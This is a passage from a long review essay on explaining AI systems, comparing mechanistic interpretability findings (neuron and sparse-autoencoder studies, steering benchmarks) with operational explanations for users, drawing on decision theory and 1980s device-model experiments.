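The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a sentence or two, which counts against the idea that networks are too complicated to explain. However, Kästner and Crook want explanations that cover a trained model's entire functional structure, and the curve circuit, their best example, covers only one ability in the early layers of InceptionV1. They answer worries about scale by saying that patterns recur within a network, that findings may carry over from one model to the next, and that software can do some of the work. They also accept that the effort may be justified only where the stakes are high. To the objection that networks may not divide into components with distinct jobs, they reply that this is a matter of degree and that we can find out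 only by trying.

### Whether neurons are the right parts

For several years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong components to use in an explanation. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many others also seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

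Researchers therefore looked for parts that are easier to interpret than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as combinations of "features", with only a few active at a time. In a 2023 study at the AI company Anthropic, which Rabiza uses as a second case, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. An evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the method assumes that features are sparse and add up linearly, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may have no causal role in the original network.

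In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the InceptionV1 study and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata reports retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons mixed unrelated things because the network lacked room, the smaller networks should have done so more. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

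The evidence for language models is less clear. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

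The number of jobs a neuron appears to have can depend on whether it is judged by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the model's output. In research from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, but its output suggests only one, which is to make "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

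The most detailed test so far is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. For each neuron, they traced the small circuit of earlier neurons that drive it and later neurons that use its output, and grouped the contexts in which the neuron plays the same role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLP blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

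AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The strictest test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore miss about a quarter of the restorable effect, even for strong activations of single neurons. It is also unclear how the errors would add up from replacing the activations of thousands of neurons at once.

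The figures for weak activations come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Tracing a computation therefore gets harder as models grow, because it means following all the neurons needed.

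Other researchers doubt that readable neurons make the larger problem much easier. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because labels for 90% of neurons would identify most of a model's parts, but most of the explanation is in how the parts combine. For example, an engineer who knows that h stands for excess debt still doesn't know that the model multiplies it by 5 and subtracts the result from income.

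### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation must meet four conditions. It must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the larger system around it, which may include prompts, search tools or other models. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that exist in the network and not just to convenient fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, giving the steps from input to output without gaps. This excludes correlations ("people with large debts are often refused") and purposes ("the model is there to prevent bad loans"). Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong, as donor C's value showed that the guess that h measured debt was wrong.

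They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's own. The second lender's procedure, which takes the lower of two numbers, is behaviourally faithful to the first lender's model because it reproduces every score. It is not explanatorily faithful, because it has no step that corresponds to excess debt. Tests that compare only outputs cannot detect this kind of error, which is a large part of why researchers intervene on internal activations.

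The definition has drawbacks. Many AI products now run a model repeatedly, give it tools or combine it with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an account of the network alone may not explain what such a system does. They also accept that the right amount of detail depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation. This need not conflict with the demand that explanations be ontic, because people can choose how closely to look at a network without choosing what they find there.

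### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that trying to explain opaque models scientifically is a mistake. Páez criticizes a 2021 paper in which Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher held that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. On their view, one could explain a network's output as Hempel would, by deriving it from all the network's weights and the input. Páez replies that the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is trivial if an "explanation" is whatever caused the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. If an explanation must be a true description that somebody could give, Páez thinks the claim is false.

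Part of the argument is that, even with every weight in view, so many nonlinear steps lie between the input and the output that nobody could see how one relates to the other. This is a correct criticism of a list of weights, and few people in mechanistic interpretability would disagree, since they set out to solve that problem. But a better description may still exist. The lender's hidden unit is also nonlinear, and three donors were enough to show what it does.

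Páez also argues that nobody can verify which parameters produced an output, because many different settings would have predicted equally well. This is an obstacle for people outside the company that owns a model, but people who have the model's files can read the parameters it is running, even if other settings might have fitted the training data just as well.

The more philosophical part of the argument is that a network is a mathematical object whose parts don't push or bind to one another, so talk of its mechanism is only an analogy. Rabiza addresses the same worry and concedes that a network's description leaves out the hardware, which strict mechanists would require. Rabiza treats such descriptions as mechanism sketches, which omit the physical details on purpose, and defines the parts by what they do to the values passing through them. A shorter reply is that Woodward's theory requires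 only that an intervention make a difference, and setting h to 0 does change A's score. Páez grants that a counterfactual theory of causation would suit machine learning better than the theories Erasmus and colleagues chose, though it has problems of its own.

The argument therefore does not rule out mechanistic explanations of networks, but it does show that calling a model explainable in principle means little. So far, true descriptions of the largest models cover only fragments of them.

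### False positives

Researchers may also fail to notice when their explanations are wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. An explanation based on intervening on a network may therefore not describe anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against definite alternatives. They also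 stress that more than one explanation may fit the same evidence. This identifiability problem is more serious than the one Páez raised, because having the model's files does not solve it.

Barez and colleagues find that the field is still some way from this standard. Researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and do not compare their methods with simple baselines such as random activations. The survey proposes judging every method by the same five criteria: whether it identifies the right parts, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the result is stable, whether interventions confirm it, and whether people can understand it. Most circuit methods also explain only the choice of a single token. A long answer or a multi-step plan involves thousands of such choices, and researchers do not yet have a good way to summarise the computation behind them. Even a mechanism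 that passes every causal test may not allow reliable control of the behaviour, because other parts of the network can also produce it.

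## What an operational explanation contains and how to measure its worth

Most people who work with an AI system can't change its internals. A loan officer who uses the lender's model can accept a decision, question it, correct the application or pass it to a colleague. An operational explanation for this officer has to cover what the system is for, when to rely on it, how to recognise a failure, what corrections are possible and what each will do. The table gives an example in which officers may rerun an application with corrected figures.

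| Part | What the loan officer learns |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The model scores applications for personal loans from income and debt. It ignores savings. |
| When to rely on it | It works well for people on a steady salary, and less well for the self-employed, whose income varies from year to year. |
| Signs of failure | The same debt appears twice in the record, or last year's income is far from the usual figure. |
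| Available corrections | The officer can fix a figure and rerun the application, or send it to a senior colleague. |
| Expected result | Removing a £2,000 debt that the record counts twice raises A's score from 20 to 30, and the lender approves. |

None of this mentions the hidden unit. The explanation has to include the score's purpose because an officer who doesn't know what the score is for can't recognise a bad one, as Polanyi argued about clocks. Without the expected result, the officer would know which actions are allowed but have no basis for choosing between them.

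Other people need a different selection. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide people into developers, operators (such as doctors and bankers), validators (such as auditors) and subjects, the people a decision affects. They match circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders to developers alone, and counterfactuals to the other three groups. They base this proposal for designers on what each group knows and wants, not on a test.

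### What doctors and teachers want to do with an explanation

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen whose buttons did nothing and described what they would do with the information on it. From 737 quotations, the researchers catalogued 60 kinds of action and 12 kinds of information that people use to take those actions.

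Thirteen of the actions happen inside the system, such as correcting an error or asking for more information. Another 17 happen outside it, such as consulting a colleague or giving up on the system. The remaining 30 are "mental state actions", such as judging how well the model performs or setting expectations about an outcome. Mental state actions came up about 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 200 for actions inside the system and 270 for actions outside it.

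That result is hard to interpret because one of the mental state actions is understanding the model's algorithm. If understanding counts as an action, any explanation that somebody understands is actionable, and the difference between mechanistic and operational explanation mostly disappears. It seems better to count a change of mind only when it could alter what the person does next, as deciding whether to use the system could. The figures are also based on what 14 people said about a picture of a system, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

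The catalogue is more useful as a list of what designers forget. The participants most often wanted cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, so they could check the output against them. They also wanted to know what would happen after they reported a mistake. One doctor thought a medical question needed an answer within about 20 minutes, and a teacher would have lost faith in a system that took a semester to update a prediction. Another teacher, told that a model was 95% accurate, asked what happened to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the error.

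When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." That outcome is good only if the application deserves more trust in the cases this doctor sees. A list of actions can't show whether it does, because the list doesn't include their results.

### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure explanations by how much they could improve a decision. They start from a standard idea in decision theory, the value of information, which is the best expected payoff with a piece of information minus the best expected payoff without it. To calculate it, one has to specify the possible actions a, the states of the world s that the person is unsure about, a payoff u(a, s) for each combination, and how likely each state is. If v is what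 the person learns before acting, then:

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

value = R(V) − R(∅)

In R(V), the person learns v and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The outer average is over everything they might learn. In R(∅), they have to choose one action for all cases.

Suppose a doctor reads X-rays with the help of a model. A new scanner produces 60% of the images, and an old one produces the rest. The model is right 95% of the time on images from the new scanner and 57.5% of the time on images from the old one. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time on both. For each image, the doctor can follow the model or ignore it. A correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

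| Images | Share | Model right | Doctor right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 60% | 95% | 70% | follow the model |
| Old scanner | 40% | 57.5% | 70% | ignore the model |
| All | 100% | 80% | 70% | follow the model |

A doctor who knows only the overall figures should always follow the model, and will be right 80% of the time (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 57.5). A doctor who also knows that the scanner matters can follow the model on images from the new scanner and ignore it on images from the old one, and will be right 85% of the time (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70). The explanation "rely on it only for the new scanner" is therefore worth 5 percentage points.

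Suppose the doctor instead gets a true and complete account of the circuit that finds the edges of the lungs. If the circuit works the same way on both kinds of image, the doctor still has no reason to treat them differently and stays at 80%. The account is worth nothing for this decision, although it might be valuable to an engineer making another one. An account of the internals that showed that the model depends on a quirk of the new scanner would be worth up to 5 points, because the doctor could then treat the two kinds of image differently.

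The value also depends on the doctor. Another doctor might be right on 80% of new images and 55% of old ones, which still averages 70%. The same explanation is worth nothing to this doctor, who should follow the model on both kinds because even on old images it is right 57.5% of the time. An unreliable sign of failure also loses most of its value. If one in five scanner labels is wrong for each kind of image, the model is right on about 68% of the images labelled "old". The first doctor's 70% is only slightly better, so the explanation is worth 1 point instead of 5.

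Most explanations in XAI are calculated from the input and the model's prediction. However, Guo and colleagues state a theorem that an ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, learns nothing from such an explanation. In the example, the scanner's name is on every image, and an ideal doctor would already know what it implied. The real doctor sees the name but doesn't know that it matters. Anyone who offers this kind of explanation is therefore assuming that people fail to use some of the information in front of them. That assumption is reasonable, and researchers can test it.

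Guo and colleagues propose testing an explanation in stages. Before involving any users, researchers calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain from all the information about each case. If the gain is small, no explanation can help much. They then collect people's unaided decisions and calculate how much useful information those decisions leave out. Finally, they give people the explanation and measure what happens. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise separates the value of an AI's output under ideal use from the value people get from it, since they may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. The measured effect on real people can be negative, but the ideal value can't, because an ideal reasoner can ignore useless information.

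Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive. None of the explanations helped noticeably, and one lowered accuracy on the beer reviews by 2 points. The calculations suggest that explanations helped with fake reviews because people were poor at spotting them unaided, but not with sentiment because people's unaided judgements already contained nearly everything useful in the explanations.

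However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so some of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading. A measured improvement shows that giving people the explanation helped, but finding out whether they used its content requires a comparison like this one.

The same method can measure the value of mechanistic information. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell from a sample of text which model had produced it, using explanations that described between one and five of the most active sparse-autoencoder features. For an ideal reasoner, the top three features contained nearly all the useful information. The judge, a language model standing in for a human, did no better with one or two features and gained 4 points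 with five. This is little evidence about how people would perform, but facts about a network's internals bear directly on the decision here because the correct verdict depends on them.

The framework also implies that beginners, who know nothing about the subject or the model's record, need an explanation that states how likely the output is to be right. A doctor can compare the model's reasons with medical knowledge and notice a bad one, but a beginner can't. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often leave estimates of uncertainty out of explainable AI.

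All of this takes the payoffs as given. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then make her decision worse by the counsellor's measure, though perhaps not by her own. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem itself is wrong.

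### Reasons that justify a decision

Some critics of XAI think we should first ask whether a decision is right. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the prevailing kinds of explanation often cannot guide action. They mainly criticize after-the-fact methods such as LIME. The simple model that LIME fits to one applicant's refusal may not fit the next applicant's, just as a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

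Babic, Cohen and the philosopher Julian Savulescu have since proposed an alternative in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They think XAI methods promise motivating reasons but fail to supply them, and that people affected by a decision need normative reasons instead.

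Babic and colleagues compare this with a court of appeal, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Similarly, if an algorithm puts a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should be able to defend that decision with reasons such as the patient's need and chance of surviving the operation, and to show that race played no part. People trust paracetamol without a full account of how it works because of the trials and institutions behind it, and Babic and colleagues think people can trust a reliable and justifiable algorithm in the same way.

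In a thought experiment meant to show that understanding is not enough for trust, a transparent algorithm for allocating organs is fair except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. But the example is also a reason to include the mechanism in an explanation, because people lose trust in this algorithm when they find out how it works. A hospital that didn't know about the rule could have defended its decisions by citing need and chance of survival, and nobody would have noticed that the defence was incomplete. Someone has to check what the algorithm responds to, by looking inside it or by testing many inputs, before a hospital can honestly say that race or cars played no part.

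A justification also serves only some of the purposes of an operational explanation. It helps Tom decide whether to accept his place or complain, but it doesn't help his surgeon notice when the algorithm has misread a blood test.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also starts from the need to judge whether a decision is justified, but is much more favourable to simplified explanations. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that lets people predict what the system will do is often good enough for this purpose, even if it is incomplete or doesn't match the system's internal workings. When a council bans tall buildings, for instance, residents want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a neural network that does a human's job, since human brains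 are at least as hard to inspect.

LIME itself provides the best example in support of this view. An image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. Snow is not a feature of wolves, so even without knowing how the network detects snow, anyone can see that the classification is unjustified.

Tests can therefore settle part of the disagreement over LIME. If its account of a refusal predicts how the model treats similar applicants, it gives applicants something real to accept or challenge, even though it simplifies. If it doesn't, Babic and Cohen's complaint is fair. The rule that gives the lender's scores without using excess debt passes both of Zerilli's tests, and A could use it to argue that the lender penalises debt too heavily.

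Accurate prediction is not always enough. Zerilli considers a tool that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well and draw attention to a real pattern, but it would be misleading because race is not an input, so a developer could not remove it. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations to fix malfunctions and improve systems.

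### When an instruction needs a reason

An operational explanation is more than an instruction if it gives an expected result for each action. "Pay off £2,000 and apply again" doesn't explain anything on its own. But if the lender adds that the repayment would raise A's score to 30, A learns what would happen under an intervention. This is the kind of information Woodward's theory requires, even though it covers only one change.

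Sometimes a person needs only the instruction. The measure that Guo and colleagues use for explanations can also be applied to reasons. A reason is worth the best payoff with both the instruction and the reason, minus the best payoff with the instruction alone. If the same action is best in every situation the person is likely to meet, the reason adds nothing. For example, the driver with the check-engine light should see a mechanic whether the trouble is fuel flow or something else.

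An instruction fails when circumstances change in a way its author did not allow for. Suppose A repays the £2,000, but A's income falls from £40,000 to £38,000 before the new application. Excess debt is now 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, the score is 38 − 12 = 26, and the lender refuses again. If A had known that the lender compares debt with income, A could have seen that a pay cut meant repaying more. If A had known the full rule, A could have calculated the extra repayment, £800.

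An operational explanation can also fail because the person can't carry out what it recommends. One doctor whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a patient might already have tried the drug gabapentin and not tolerated it. This doctor wanted to use information about the model's variables to think of other treatments, which a bare recommendation doesn't help with.

Or the person may have evidence that the instruction is wrong. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that recommends a lower dose of blood pressure medication. A standard XAI method would list numerical contributions from age, blood pressure and kidney tests. Under the paper's proposal, a language model would instead write that the patient's blood pressure has been good for a month and that her kidneys show some decline. A doctor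 who knows that the kidney results belong to someone else can reject the recommendation at once.

This only works if the kidney results affected the recommendation. A language model can write a medically sensible sentence about any recommendation, whether or not the sentence describes what the system did. Meske and colleagues trace the distinction between explaining a program's behaviour and justifying it to the computer scientist William Swartout, who drew it in 1983. Swartout's program could justify its advice because it kept a record of the knowledge used to build it. Without such a record, the doctor can still use Zerilli's test, which is to change the kidney results and see whether the recommendation changes.

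People also need reasons when they have to justify a decision to someone else. Telling a patient's family only that the decision came from the system is a poor answer, even when the system was right. Many of the actions in Mansi and colleagues' catalogue involve sharing a rationale or helping another person understand, and in some settings the law requires reasons.

In the most dangerous cases, the instruction looks sound and nobody notices that a reason is missing. Zerilli discusses a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that treated these patients as low-risk because of this finding could withhold the care that lowered their risk. A complete account of the model's internals would confirm that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but the reason is in how hospitals treat asthma, which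 a doctor is more likely to know than an engineer.

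## When knowing the mechanism helps people use or change a system

A true account of a system's internals can be very useful to one person and useless to another, so it would help to know beforehand which accounts people will be able to use. Psychologists studied this question in the 1980s with much simpler machines than neural networks. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) starts from two strong but contradictory intuitions. One is that people must operate a device better if they know how it works. The other is that this knowledge makes little difference, since almost anyone can dial an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network connects it. Kieras and Bovair call a user's knowledge of how a device works inside a "device model", as distinct from knowledge of the procedures for operating it.

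### Learning to fire the phasers

The device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. In the first experiment, 20 people learned by rote which controls to operate in which order. Another 20 first learned a model of the device based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fires a starship's phasers (energy weapons). Power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which feeds a main and a secondary accumulator. The knob selects one accumulator, the matching button releases its energy to the phasers, and the light flashes when they fire. Other lights show whether the booster and the main accumulator are working, but the secondary accumulator has no light.

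This second group had to pass a quiz on the device model before going on. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took a test straight after training, another in which the experimenters invited them to take shortcuts, and a third a week later.

| | Device model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
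| Correct over all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair had made some of the procedures inefficient on purpose. For example, the training required people to select an accumulator and press the button even if the booster's light stayed off. Those steps were pointless, because no energy can reach the phasers when the light is off. People who knew what the light meant could work this out for themselves.

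However, the device model took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so the group that learned it spent about six minutes longer in training overall. Whether the extra time was worthwhile depends on how much people use the panel afterwards, and for what.

Three procedures accounted for 617 of the 760 seconds saved. One was the first procedure people learned. The other two dealt with a broken accumulator, which is fixed by switching to the other accumulator. This is obvious to someone who knows that there are two stores of energy, but it seems arbitrary if all they have seen is a knob with letters on it. The groups did not differ significantly on the other seven procedures.

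The group with the device model made fewer errors in total than the rote group (174 against 300), but it more often wrongly concluded that the device could not work and never pressed the button. This mistake made up 28% of its errors, or about 49, compared with 5%, or about 15, in the rote group. Kieras and Bovair take the different pattern of errors as evidence that the device model did not just make people try harder.

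Both the device model group and the rote group did badly on one malfunction, in which the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. According to the device model, the fault must then be in the phasers, so using the other accumulator won't help. Most people tried it anyway, apparently because they had picked up a general habit of trying both. A week later, only 11% of the device model group's attempts were correct, against 21% of the rote group's. So people may fail to draw a conclusion even when they have learned everything it follows from.

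### Working out the procedures

Kieras and Bovair hypothesized that a device model helps only if people can infer the operating procedures from it. They tested this in a second experiment with ten people, five of whom learned the device model. This time nobody taught them any procedures, and all ten people had to think aloud while working out how to make the light flash.

All five people with the device model began with the main accumulator and succeeded in an average of 7.4 actions; the minimum was seven. Four of the five in the rote group found the secondary accumulator first, which takes only five actions, but they needed an average of 26. Over the first two rounds of malfunctions, the rote group tried 16.9 actions per problem and the device model group tried 8.8. The rote group caught up by its third round, and both groups ended with similar procedures, but the device model group had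 found theirs with less searching.

The recordings support this explanation. People with the device model gave reasons such as a component not getting power. Those without it worked from left to right or tried every combination, and some of them pressed buttons with the power off. One said the device seemed "totally random", and others suspected the experimenters of tricking them. With only ten people, the exact percentages mean little, but the two groups clearly reasoned differently.

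If the hypothesis is right, a device model can be shallow, or even fictional. Nobody learned how an accumulator stores energy, and the panel was run by a laboratory computer, with no booster or phasers inside. The story helped because it gave the correct relations between the controls, the hidden states and the lights. It would not count as a mechanistic explanation, which must refer to things that exist in the system, and an engineer could not have used it to repair the computer.

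Kieras and Bovair also conclude that people who already have the procedures they need gain nothing from a device model. They expect a model to help with new devices, faults, unfamiliar goals, inefficient procedures and partly forgotten procedures. Telephone users are rarely in any of these situations. Even experts seem to rely mostly on procedures. In Kieras (1985), *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*, people with years of experience in electronics described various devices, and they said much more about how to operate them than about how they worked inside. Kieras thinks the task setup was partly responsible, because students in a follow-up study said more about the internal workings when asked directly.

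### From what a feature detects to what it does

An AI developer who wants to change a language model's behaviour can write a different prompt, train the model further, or alter its activations while it runs. By Kieras and Bovair's test, a finding about the model's internals is useful to this developer if it lets them infer which change will have the desired effect. Similarly, the lender's engineer can work out what a multiplier of 2.5 would do because they know that their model multiplies excess debt by 5.

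Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, seem to offer something similar for language models. Each feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations when it is on. If a feature comes on when the input is about baseball, a developer might infer that adding its direction to the activations, which is called steering, will make the model write about baseball.

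In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this inference on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, at two layers in each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features and steered the model towards each concept while it responded to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer with a zero on any of them, such as one that only repeats "baseball", scores zero overall.

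One of the rival methods was to prompt the model to include the concept, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Wu and colleagues also measured how well the methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | instructs the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | trains a small addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
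| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | trains a simple classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simply subtracting one average from another. The linear probe is almost the best detector in the table but the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick better autoencoder features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A developer who knows what a feature responds to therefore can't safely infer what will happen when they turn it up. Similarly, what makes the password-cracking neuron described by Shone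 and Dunlap fire gives a poor idea of what it adds to the output.

The comparison puts sparse autoencoders at some disadvantage. Developers trained these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting a large advantage. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that software wrote the feature labels, and that many labels describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those labels with the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They chose features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. These features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA on several of the forums, though not as well as prompting.

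Some of the gain came from simpler concepts, which also made prompting work better. But the new features nearly matched prompting on whether the concept appeared in the answer, so better labels explain much of the earlier failure. Screening the features for their effect on the output also made little difference. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use features that detect a concept to control the output, at least when the features' labels are accurate. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for testing whether a label is right, not for use in products.

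### Judging findings by what people can do with them

Orgad and colleagues want tests like AxBench to become standard. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. If a prompt or a little fine-tuning works as well, a method that requires expertise in the model's internals adds nothing in practice. They think researchers should also check that a change doesn't affect unrelated abilities and that the finding holds for other models and settings.

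Orgad and colleagues grade interpretability research on how concrete the proposed action is, from "could inform safety research" to an exact specification, and on how well anyone has tested that the action works. Much of the field scores low on both. They blame incentives as well as methods, because a paper can be accepted for a new technique without showing any use for it. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Access is another obstacle, because most of the methods need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually don't release.

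Orgad and colleagues give examples of interpretability work that has proved useful, though they do not ask every project to be useful immediately. Schut and colleagues found concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero that human grandmasters could learn from. Agia and colleagues estimated which demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's training, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. The second example concerns the influence of training data more than the robot's internal mechanism, which shows how broadly Orgad and colleagues define interpretability. They admit that such successes are a small part of the literature. Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, was more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that success stories were increasing fast even though many people still dismissed the field.

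### Eight experts with a slider

The clearest evidence of how developers use internal findings comes from a small set of interviews. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two faults to fix in CLIP, the image model that had mistaken an apple for the thing named on its paper label. In the first task, words in an image again overrode what the image showed. In the second, CLIP matched pictures of women to lower-status jobs than it did pictures of men, such as nurse instead of doctor.

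The participants used a web tool that splits CLIP's activations into components with a sparse autoencoder and ranks the components by their contribution to a prediction. At first they could only view this list and sample images for each component. Then the researchers switched on a slider that can adjust a component's activation from zero to double its original value. One participant turned down the text components in a picture of a banana and turned up the banana ones. The model's confidence in "zebra" fell from 72% to 11%, and "banana" rose to 80%.

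All eight participants corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Six stated a hypothesis about the cause before using the slider. When participants had only the list, those who trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. With the slider, six trusted them because they had seen the prediction change.

But one participant corrected the text fault after four attempts without recognising what was wrong or which component was responsible, much like Kieras and Bovair's rote group, who tried controls until the right light came on. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did to a component's activation. Most of the others thought it changed the model's weights, and one thought it retrained the model. They could all operate the tool anyway, because it immediately showed the result of every change.

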